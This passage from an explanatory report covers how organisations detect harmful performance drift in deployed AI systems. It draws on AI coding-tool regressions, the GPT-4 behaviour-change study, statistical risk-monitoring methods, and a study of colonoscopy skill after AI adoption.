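In April 2026 Anthropic reported a second case, in which the model service worked normally but the product around it did not. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identified three changes to Claude Code.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the tool appear frozen. In its own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Whether this drift was harmful depends on the tolerances a customer had set for quality and waiting time.

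The second change, on 26 March, introduced a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the tool was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Instead it deleted reasoning at every later turn as well, so Claude no longer had its reasons for earlier edits and began to repeat itself. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

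On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3 percent drop on one, and removed the instruction on 20 April.

Fortune (2026) reported that by then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". A company that tested Claude only through the programming interface (API) would have found nothing wrong while its developers struggled with Claude Code. Companies therefore need to run their tests through the same product that their staff use.

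OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding tool, Codex, and found several small faults but no single large one, as described in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. Users were also connecting more outside tools, and more of their sessions ran long enough to need compaction, in which the model replaces a long conversation with a summary. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance fell with each compaction in a session.

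OpenAI's investigation may have missed a fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch describes one that shipped on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings, and reports that nobody identified the cause until January 2026.

In all these cases users complained before the provider found a cause. Complaints are a good reason to run a test, but they are weak evidence of drift, because people also notice more of a model's limitations as they use it more.

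### What changed in ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known early attempt to measure such changes shows how much depends on the test. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
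| Saying whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that passes its tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removing any surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Answering medical exam questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answering multi-step questions through a search program | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running even though the code itself was correct more often than before. The search program instead had trouble with the March version, which often failed to follow the fixed answer format the program required.

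Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less able. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study measured behaviour (what a model does with a given prompt) and not capability (what it can do with a suitable one). The first version of the study had not checked whether the code was correct without the formatting marks, and its test of whether the model could identify primes used only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

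Chen and colleagues' revised study, which the table uses, includes 500 composite numbers and still finds a large fall. Its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is probably due to the choice of numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with any factor below 30, while the revised study drew from all composites, many of which are easy to recognise because they are even or end in 5.

The criticism is right about capability, but a change in behaviour can do as much damage. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would have seen its success rate fall from 52 to 10 percent. Grading the output both as delivered and after cleaning would have shown the cause, and a few lines of code to strip the marks would have fixed it.

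### Rerunning a fixed set of tasks

An organisation can check whether a hosted model has changed by saving a set of real tasks with known right answers, running them at deployment, and running them again on a schedule. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with ChatGPT, collecting answers to questions from 21 benchmarks both monthly and daily. An organisation's own tasks are more useful to it than public benchmarks because they resemble the work it cares about.

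For each run, teams need to log the model version, the product and its version, the route to the model, the system prompt and every setting. The route matters because the 2025 misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, compared with 16 percent on Anthropic's own service. The same model name can also refer to different versions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), from 6 August the name GPT-5.6 Sol referred to a new version in ordinary ChatGPT chats and to the July version in Codex.

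Changing a model's settings can affect its results more than changing its version. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how keeping the model's earlier reasoning and turning on compaction raised its scores on a set of puzzle games. An analyst who didn't know about those settings could easily have credited the gain to a better model.

Language models also answer partly at random, so the organisation should run the whole test set at least twice at the baseline. Chen and colleagues did this with an opinion survey. Two runs of the March version of GPT-3.5 differed on 2.8 percent of answers, and two runs of the June version on 7.0 percent. Between March and June, 27 percent of the answers changed, far more than chance would explain.

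Comparing the runs task by task is also useful. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four points, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed. The June version had corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Staff who had learned where the old version went wrong would have been looking for mistakes in the wrong places.

### How many tasks are enough

Suppose an AI agent completes 90 percent of its tasks at the baseline, and the organisation wants to notice a fall to 85 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each check and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall. If each run uses a fresh random sample of tasks, the number needed per run is approximately:

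n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.645 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.842 from the chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.85, this gives 6.18 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 540 tasks in each run. With only 100 tasks per run, the organisation would miss the fall about seven times in ten.

Reusing the same tasks reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty between samples no longer add noise. Only tasks whose results change affect the measured difference. Suppose 7.5 percent of tasks go from pass to fail and 2.5 percent go from fail to pass, again a net fall of five points. The term in square brackets becomes the total share that changed minus the square of the net fall, or 0.10 − 0.0025. The number of tasks needed drops to about 240. If more results flip at random, the organisation needs more tasks.

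When a team runs 50 tasks five times each, the repeats give a more precise measurement of those tasks but add no information about the rest of the organisation's work. Running 250 different tasks would cover more of that work.

The same formula helps explain why Anthropic's first fault went unnoticed. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a fault in 0.8 percent of requests would have lowered a 90 percent success rate by only 0.7 points. Detecting that drop with fresh samples would take about 22,000 tasks per run. Short faults are also hard to catch because they can fall between tests. A quick weekly test would have had about a one in three chance of falling within the 56.5 hours when Opus 4.1 was faulty. Spreading the tasks over the week makes it more likely that some will run during a short fault, but fewer will than if a single quick test happened to coincide with it.

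### Why live tasks are also necessary

A fixed test set gets less useful with age. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, Willison (2026) reported that the model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released less than six months earlier. Once a model passes nearly every task, the set can't measure further improvement, and a moderate decline may show up only on harder tasks that the set doesn't include.

The tasks can also leak into training data. A later model may then reproduce memorized answers and score higher without handling new work any better. Editor J, in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, mentions a researcher who found that Opus 4.7 reproduced known solutions word for word on 11 of 40 cybersecurity challenges. This report is second-hand, but the risk is familiar, and Chen and colleagues chose recent programming problems to avoid it. Keeping the tasks private helps if the contract with the provider rules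 out training on them.

A fixed set of tasks also misses new uses and unusual conditions. If the tasks are all short, they will not show that Codex gets worse after several compactions. If a script runs them without a break, no session will sit idle for an hour, so Claude Code's forgetting bug will not appear.

The organisation therefore also needs to grade a random sample of live tasks from each period. The live sample reflects current work and conditions, but its score can also change because the work has changed. If the live score falls while the fixed score stays steady, the cause may be a harder mix of tasks, which reweighting can reveal, or a fault that the fixed set never triggers. If both fall, the model or the product has probably changed, as long as the grading has not.

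The organisation can add new task types from the live sample to the fixed set. It should run the old and new sets side by side at least once, since otherwise a change in the questions will look like a change in the model.

### When the grader changes

Many organisations use a second language model to grade the first, because people can't read hundreds of answers every week. If a provider hosts the grader, the grader can change in the same ways.

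Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 answers right in both January and June. In January the grader passes 95 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, so the measured score is 0.90 × 95 + 0.10 × 20 = 87.5 percent. By June an update has made the grader stricter, so it passes 90 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. The measured score drops to 81.5 percent, although the agent is as accurate as before.

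A more lenient grader can hide a decline in the agent's accuracy. If the agent falls to 85 right answers out of 100 while the grader starts to pass 98 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, the score is 87.8 percent, slightly higher than in January.

Saved outputs let an organisation distinguish a change in the model from a change in the grader. The organisation gives the January answers to the June grader. If their score moves by more than it does between two runs of the same grader, the grader has changed, and a fair comparison uses one grader for both months' answers. People should also grade a few hundred of the saved answers, both right and wrong, so that the organisation can check each new version of the grader against the same human grades. Human graders can also become stricter or more lenient, which the organisation can detect by mixing some undated old answers into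 each new batch.

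## A statistical alarm for harmful change only

An organisation that grades live cases has to decide how much worse the results must get before it raises an alarm. Many monitoring tools instead raise an alarm whenever the incoming data stop resembling the baseline data. Some of those changes are harmless, like the change in chest X-rays during COVID-19 that hardly affected the model's AUROC. Every alarm about a harmless change takes up staff time and adds to alert fatigue.

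In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) propose raising an alarm only when a system's risk has risen by more than a tolerance. Risk here means the average loss, where a loss is a number measuring how wrong one output is. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate.

It can be hard to guess which changes are harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits, distorted the digits in several ways and tested whether the error rate had risen by more than ten percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently cause such a rise. Moving them within the image did, although this is arguably the mildest of the distortions to a human eye.

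### How the test works

The test chooses between two hypotheses:

H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε  against  H₁: R_T > R_S + ε

R_S is the risk at the baseline, R_T is the risk on live cases and ε is the tolerance. Dolin and colleagues' performance test for hospitals has the same form, with performance in place of risk.

Nobody knows either risk exactly, because both come from samples. The test therefore uses an upper confidence bound on the baseline risk, U, and a lower confidence bound on the live risk, L. It raises an alarm when

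L > U + ε

Both bounds favour the system, so the alarm sounds only if even these favourable estimates show that the risk has risen too far. A false alarm can happen only if at least one bound is wrong. If each has at most a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent.

The simplest bounds come from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to independent cases with a loss between 0 and 1. The margin to add to the observed risk, or subtract from it, is

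margin = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of labelled cases and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong.

Suppose a system made errors on 10 percent of 2,000 baseline cases, and the organisation tolerates a rise of 2 percentage points. With δ = 0.025, the baseline margin is 3.0 points, so U is 13.0 percent and the alarm threshold is 15.0 percent. The system now makes errors on 20 percent of live cases. The table shows the result of a single check after 500 or 1,000 labelled cases.

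| Labelled live cases | Observed error rate | Margin | Lower bound | Threshold | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 6.1 points | 13.9% | 15.0% | No |
| 1,000 | 20% | 4.3 points | 15.7% | 15.0% | Yes |

The test raises no alarm at 500 cases, even though the observed error rate has doubled, partly because the baseline is small. With 10,000 baseline cases, the threshold would have been 13.4 percent, and 500 live cases would have been enough to raise the alarm. An organisation can't easily collect those extra baseline cases later.

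Hoeffding's bound is also wider than necessary when losses vary little from case to case. Podkopaev and Ramdas prefer bounds that adapt to the variation in the data. In one of their simulations, 1,000 baseline cases gave a margin of about 2.5 points, whereas Hoeffding's formula gives 4.3 points at the 97.5 percent level.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

The guarantee in the example holds for a single check with a sample size fixed in advance. Most organisations want to check continuously, which makes false alarms more likely. If a team tests a fresh sample every week with a 5 percent false alarm rate, it has a 51 percent chance of at least one false alarm within 14 weeks. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that a year of daily checks at this rate will almost certainly produce false alarms.

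Adding new cases to one growing sample slows the problem but does not solve it, because the observed average keeps fluctuating. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated stable streams of up to 1,000 cases and recalculated a standard 90 percent lower bound as the data arrived. At any given point the bound was wrong in about 10 percent of streams, as intended, but the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10 percent.

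Popular monitoring software can have the same fault. Farran ran seven drift detectors from an open-source library, with their default settings, on 10,000 simulated streams. Four of them raised a false alarm in more than 90 percent of the streams within 2,500 cases during which nothing had changed. Tuning would probably have improved them, but many users keep the defaults.

One remedy is to divide the permitted false alarm rate among the checks, for example half for the first check, a quarter for the second and so on. This keeps the total within the limit, but later checks get such a small share that the bounds stop narrowing as data accumulate. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that shrinking the shares more slowly works better but still gives wider bounds than a method designed for continuous checking.

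That method is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds with a single guarantee that covers them all. A lower bound at the 97.5 percent level has at most a 2.5 percent chance of ever exceeding the true risk, however long the monitoring lasts and however often anyone checks it.

How this is possible can be illustrated with a betting game. Suppose someone claims that the live error rate is at most 12 percent. A bettor starts with $1 and bets on errors, case by case, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 12 percent. The bettor can change the bet size but can never borrow. If the claim is true, no strategy makes money on average, so their expected wealth never exceeds $1. The chance of ever reaching $40 is then at most 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, since a larger chance would push the expected wealth above $1.

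The organisation can therefore reject the claim as soon as the bettor reaches $40, no matter how many times it has checked the data. Repeating the bets against every possible error rate gives the confidence sequence. Its lower bound at any moment is the lowest error rate the bets have not ruled out.

Checking continuously requires a wider margin than checking once. In the continuous version of Hoeffding's bound that Podkopaev and Ramdas describe, the margin at 1,000 cases is about 6.1 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for a single check. The lower bound in the example would be 13.9 percent, so there would be no alarm yet. If the error rate stayed at 20 percent, the alarm would come after about 1,700 labelled cases. A single check could have raised it after about 750, but only if the organisation had known in advance to check then.

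### When trouble starts late

If the live risk keeps changing, the test applies to its average since monitoring began, so a long good period can delay the alarm. Suppose the error rate stays at 10 percent for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 20 percent. The average reaches 12 percent, the limit in the example, only after another 2,500 cases. The alarm comes even later, because the lower bound lies below the average.

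Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a solution that starts a new test at every case and raises an alarm as soon as any test does. A test that starts just after the jump leaves the earlier good period out of its average. However, the guarantee changes from a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm to an average wait of at least 1/δ cases before one. With δ at 5 percent, that minimum is only 20 cases. To guarantee an average wait of at least 10,000 cases, an organisation has to set δ to 0.0001, which makes each test slower to react.

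### Estimating errors without labels

The test needs correct answers for a sample of live cases, and these may arrive months late. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), by a team at J.P. Morgan, adapts the test to work without them. The team trains a second model to estimate the size of the first model's error on each case. This can be easier than the original task, because the second model only needs to recognise the kinds of case that the first handles badly.

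The estimates are rough, so the method uses them only to separate probable large errors from the rest. The analyst uses labelled baseline data to set two thresholds, one for what counts as a large error and one for how high an estimate must be before the second model flags a case. The analyst picks the pair that catches the most large errors while keeping fewer than 20 percent of the flags mistaken. During live use, the monitor counts the flags, subtracts the baseline rate of mistaken flags and tests whether the remainder has risen.

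Suppose the second model flags 100 of 1,000 baseline cases, 80 of them correctly. If it later flags 180 of 1,000, the method infers that at least 160 of these have large errors, twice as many as before. (The actual test also allows for sampling error.)

This inference assumes that mistaken flags do not become more common than at the baseline. If a hospital buys a scanner and the first model reads its unusual-looking images well, mistaken flags could still rise from 20 to 100 per 1,000 and cause a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of the assumption in realistic settings, though they do not claim that it always holds exactly.

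The method can also miss harm because the second model uses only the inputs. It cannot detect when the correct answers change but the inputs do not, as when the house-hunter becomes interested in property adverts.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on data about house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. They created 7,273 changes by removing some kinds of cases from the training data and then gradually reintroducing them. They counted a change as harmful if the same method raised an alarm when it had the true labels. Without labels, the method detected 83 percent of the harmful changes, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which averaged the estimated errors directly, detected 67 percent, and 41 percent of its alarms were false.

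A test on US census data was harder. The researchers trained a separate model for each state on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then applied each model to the other states and to years up to 2018. The change started at case 3,300. The method detected 48 percent of the harmful changes, at case 3,727 on average, and only 1.9 percent of its alarms were false. The simpler version detected 1 percent of the harmful changes. These results suggest that an alarm from the method deserves attention, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that no harmful change has occurred.

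### Combining a few true labels with many predicted ones

Many organisations can afford some true labels, just not enough. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, supplement them with predicted labels from another model, which can be a large language model. They use the cases with true labels to correct the predicted ones:

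estimated risk = predicted-label risk on unlabelled cases + (true risk − predicted-label risk) on labelled cases

Suppose the predicted labels give a system an error rate of 12 percent on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases, they give an error rate of 13 percent, but the true rate is 18 percent. Adding this five-point difference to the 12 percent gives an estimate of 17 percent.

This estimate is right on average even if the labelling model is poor. A good labelling model makes it less noisy, which narrows the confidence bounds and triggers the alarm sooner. The full method also weights the predicted labels, using earlier data to set the weight, so that it relies less on a poor labelling model. Because the method recalculates the correction in every round, it still works if the grader changes.

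Zhang and colleagues' guarantee holds for any labelling model and any kind of shift, so they call it assumption-free. But it does require the labelled and unlabelled cases in each round to be independent random draws from the same population. If a support team labels only the tickets that customers complained about, the correction will be wrong for the other tickets.

In the experiments, each time step brought one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. In an image classification task with steadily increasing noise, the risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

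The researchers also monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model from 2024, as it answered questions that became harder from step 200. The risk passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 using true labels alone. The average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the labelling model and at step 509 with a much smaller one.

With one true label per step, the method saved 30 to 40 labels in the main comparisons and about 80 with GPT-4.1. That saving matters if each label takes an hour of a specialist's time, but if labels are cheap, buying more is simpler. The researchers also allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm, and lowering that limit to 5 percent would delay all these alarms.

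### Input alarms and risk alarms compared

*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two kinds of alarm on the same simulated mobile phone network. In the simulation, a pretrained model estimates how the radio channel distorts each signal. Nobody can observe the true channel, but phones regularly transmit known signals, called pilots. The researchers hid some of the pilots from the model and compared its predictions for them with what the antennas received, after correcting for noise. This let them estimate the model's error without labels.

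They compared this error monitor with a detector of changes in the input data and a detector of changes in the model's internal activity. They set each to raise false alarms in 5 percent of time windows under one baseline radio condition, then varied the conditions. They counted a window as harmful if the model's error was at least 1.5 times its baseline level and as benign if it was at most 1.2 times.

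| Monitor | Harmful windows flagged | Benign windows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Error on hidden pilots | 82% | 9% |
| Changes in internal activity | 58% | 34% |
| Changes in input data | 38% | 31% |

The input detector flagged 43 percent of windows in one benign condition, where the model was more accurate than at baseline. It flagged only 13 percent in another condition, where the signal's echoes were more spread out in time and the model did much worse.

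When the researchers averaged over five windows, the input detector flagged 53 percent of benign windows, up from 31 percent, because the extra data made it better at detecting any change, harmful or not. With the same averaging, the error monitor flagged 96 percent of harmful windows and 8 percent of benign ones.

Hidden pilots gave the error monitor a noisy version of the right answer within moments, an advantage most organisations lack. A bank has no such quick check on a loan that may default next year. The study was also a simulation with a small model. It is good evidence that input changes are a poor substitute for measured error, but it doesn't show that other organisations can measure error as easily.

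### Why input monitors cannot reliably identify harm

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, November 2026), a study of pretrained models that make predictions from tables of data, gives a general reason for these mistakes. If the right answer for each case stays the same, a model's accuracy changes only when cases move into or out of the region where it makes mistakes. A monitor based on the cases' features also reacts to movement elsewhere, so its alarms cannot match harm perfectly.

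Suppose a lender's model is wrong about half of self-employed applicants and right about everyone else. At baseline, 10 percent of applicants are self-employed, 20 percent are students and 70 percent are employees, so the error rate is 5 percent. The table shows two possible changes, with the population stability index for each.

| | Baseline | More students | More self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
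| Self-employed | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Students | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Employees | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| Stability index | – | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Error rate | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The usual rule of thumb classes the harmless change as substantial, but not the one that doubles the error rate. A lower threshold would catch the harmful change but would still flag the harmless one. To tell them apart, the lender needs labels that show which applicants the model gets wrong. Amoukou and colleagues' second model is meant to learn the pattern of mistakes from baseline labels, so it works only while that pattern stays roughly the same.

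Nguyen and colleagues also built their own monitor, which briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on a new batch of cases while still giving right answers on a small labelled reference set. These aims conflict if the new cases resemble the old ones, so the loss on the reference set stays high. If the new cases are very different, the model can meet both aims and the loss falls, so an unusually low loss triggers the alarm.

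The researchers tested the monitor on 14 datasets, seven with harmful changes (an accuracy drop of more than 4.8 points) and seven with benign ones. With a model called TabICL, the monitor flagged at least 99 percent of batches for six of the harmful changes and 71 percent for the seventh. It was less reliable on benign changes, raising no alarm on at least 87 percent of batches in three of those datasets but flagging every batch in two others.

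A standard test for changes in distribution did worse on the benign datasets, flagging every batch in five of the seven, including one in which the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points. The comparison somewhat favours the new monitor, because the researchers used known examples of shifted data to choose its learning rate. They report similar average detection with a fixed rate.

### Why input alarms are still useful

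Input alarms need no labels, so they can come much sooner. Suppose a hospital model predicts outcomes within 30 days and scores 50 patients a day. If its error rate jumps to 20 percent, as in the earlier example, collecting 1,000 affected patients takes 20 days and the last of their outcomes arrives about 30 days later, so the risk alarm comes around day 50. If the cause is a laboratory connection that has started sending blank values, a count of missing inputs could reveal it on the first day.

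Input alarms also help staff find the cause of a problem, such as new patients or a broken connection, whereas a risk alarm shows only that errors have increased. Input alarms are also valuable when a system receives a kind of case that was absent from the baseline, because the organisation has no evidence about the risk on such cases. And they don't depend on recorded outcomes, which treatment can distort, as in the sepsis example. Darabi and colleagues likewise suggest that drift detectors may complement direct error monitoring.

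An input alarm is a good reason to check the data feed and label more live cases, but a poor reason to retrain or switch off a system that may be working well. A risk alarm is a much better reason to retrain the system or switch it off. Confidence sequences are useful here because they remain valid if the organisation decides midway to collect more labels. The organisation still has to label a random sample, since a sample of suspicious cases would overstate the risk.

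### Who chooses the loss

The test guarantees a low rate of false alarms for whatever loss the organisation chooses, even one that measures harm poorly. Suppose a diagnostic system misses 20 sick patients and wrongly flags 80 healthy ones per 1,000 patients. A year later it misses 60 and wrongly flags 40. The error rate is 10 percent both times, so a test on the error rate would find no harm, even though the system now misses three times as many sick patients.

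Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for a loss that weights some mistakes more heavily than others, though statistics can't determine the right weights. If a missed patient counts as 1 and a wrongly flagged patient as 0.1, the total loss in this example rises from 28 to 64 per 1,000 patients. If both count as 1, it stays at 100.

People will disagree about how much weight to give each kind of mistake, because nurses deal with the false alarms and patients suffer from the missed diagnoses. A vendor may prefer whichever weights make its product look stable. The organisation that uses the system should therefore set the weights itself, after hearing from both staff and patients, and record them with the tolerance.

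The loss also has to match how people use the output. In the wireless study, Darabi and colleagues' error monitor could switch between the pretrained model and a conventional method. Under a schedule of changing conditions, this switching gave a lower average error in the channel estimates than always using the conventional method. But the receiver failed to decode 33 to 39 percent of data blocks, compared with 16 to 17 percent with the conventional method alone.

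The monitor had measured the error accurately, but not the kind of error that mattered most. More of the pretrained model's error lay in the direction the receiver was sensitive to. When the researchers switched to a measure that counted only errors in that direction, the failure rate dropped to 19 to 20 percent, still slightly higher than the conventional method's.

If staff act on predicted probabilities, the error rate is also a poor loss. Suppose an event happens in 70 percent of a group of cases, and the probability a model gives these cases rises from 70 to 90 percent. The model predicts the event either way, so its error rate stays at 30 percent. But its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), rises from 0.21 to 0.25.

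Farran's own monitor detects changes in calibration directly, and it raised false alarms in only 3.8 percent of the simulated streams. But it also raises an alarm when calibration improves, so someone has to check the direction of the change each time.

An absolute tolerance can be too loose when the baseline error rate is low. If the baseline is 0.5 percent, a tolerance of two percentage points lets errors rise fivefold before they count as harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a relative tolerance, which limits the rise to a proportion of the baseline risk. With a limit of 20 percent, any error rate above 0.6 percent would count as harmful, but confirming such a small rise would take far more labelled cases.

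### What an average hides about small groups

Even a well-chosen loss is an average over all cases. Suppose 5 percent of patients belong to a group whose error rate rises from 10 to 40 percent, while everyone else's stays at 10 percent. The overall error rate rises to only 11.5 percent. That is within a tolerance of two points, so the test would classify the change as harmless however much data is collected.

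In Amoukou and colleagues' experiment with photographs of celebrities, the image model also had a weakness that was hard to see in the averages. It did badly on men with blond hair, who were a small part of the data. The researchers created a harmful shift by giving it more of these photographs. The model had done badly on this group from the start, but this noticeably lowered its average performance only when the group grew.

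The solution is to run a separate test for each group that matters, but small groups supply few labels. In the example, 2,000 baseline patients would include about 100 from the affected group. With so few, the upper bound on the group's baseline error rate is 23.6 percent, and the alarm threshold is 25.6 percent. To raise an alarm at an observed error rate of 40 percent, the hospital needs about 90 labelled live cases from the group. A random sample would have to contain about 1,800 patients to include that many. Labelling extra patients from the group takes less work, but the hospital has to pick them at random within the group and analyse them separately.

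Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5 percent across ten groups, the hospital can allow each group 0.5 percent, which makes Hoeffding's margins about 27 percent wider. This is another reason to choose a few groups in advance.

Changes that affect only some cases can also take much longer to detect. In Farran's simulations, the calibration monitor needed 77 cases on average to detect a sudden change that affected all inputs. When the change began in part of the input range and spread in stages, the monitor needed 1,919.

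## Colonoscopy with and without AI: measuring unaided skill

An AI system's error rate doesn't show how well its users would work without it. To measure unaided skill, an organisation needs cases that people handle without AI, a way to score the results, and scores from before it adopted the AI. Researchers have had all three in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube.

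During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI software can help by drawing a box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth.

### Adenoma detection as a skill baseline

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of a doctor's colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds adenomas in 30 of 100 patients has an ADR of 30 percent, whether each of those patients had one adenoma or five.

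The ADR makes a good baseline because many clinics already track it, so they often have figures from before the AI was introduced. Laboratory examination of the removed tissue confirms which growths are adenomas. The rate also matters to patients. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) note in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* that people whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. The rate is useful even when nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor missed, because if two doctors see similar patients, the one with the lower rate is probably missing more.

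The comparison fails if the patients differ. In the Polish study described below, doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 15 percent of younger ones.

AI may also weaken the link between the ADR and cancer. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to a medical journal, current software mainly increases detection of very small adenomas, and it is unclear how much finding them helps patients. A clinic should therefore record aided and unaided procedures separately, and count larger adenomas as well.

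### Detection at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues used the ADR to look for a loss of skill at four Polish centres (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with unaided ones from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

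| Period | Procedures | With an adenoma | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

In the 1,443 unaided procedures, the ADR fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients and between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

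The last row of the table shows that even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, though this difference could be chance. Perhaps using AI made the doctors less attentive and the software only partly made up for it. Or perhaps something else that winter lowered detection on all days.

It is also unclear whether the fall harmed patients. The doctors still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy, and they found six cancers before and eight after. UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* suggests that this is because cancers and large growths are easier to see. But the study included too few cancers to detect a moderate change in how many the doctors missed.

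### What else changed that winter

Patients who had unaided procedures after the AI arrived were younger than those before (a median age of 59, down from 62), which would lower the ADR. More of them were men (45 percent, up from 38), which would raise it. The odds ratio was 0.70 before adjustment and hardly changed after it. However, the analysis split age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37 percent of patients.

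Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also found it unclear whether the trial's random schedule covered everyone in the later unaided group. Budzyń and colleagues write that the software switched on and off by date for these patients too, which would give staff less choice over who got AI.

The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that busier, more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They accept that this could have affected the results.

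The doctors' total workload may have risen less than these figures suggest, because the study did not count the screening procedures that stopped. The study also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would help show whether they were hurrying.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues reply that they chose short periods because such experienced doctors were unlikely to change for other reasons in so little time. This is a fair answer to worries about gradual trends, but it doesn't address a sudden change, such as the suspension of screening, or differences between autumn and winter.

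The fall also varied between centres.

| Centre | ADR before | ADR after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could have exaggerated the falls at centres 1 and 3, but it would explain the overall fall only if the four centres together had had an unusually good autumn. A change in the mix of centres doesn't explain the overall fall, because the later ADR would still have been 22.1 percent if each centre had kept its earlier share of procedures.

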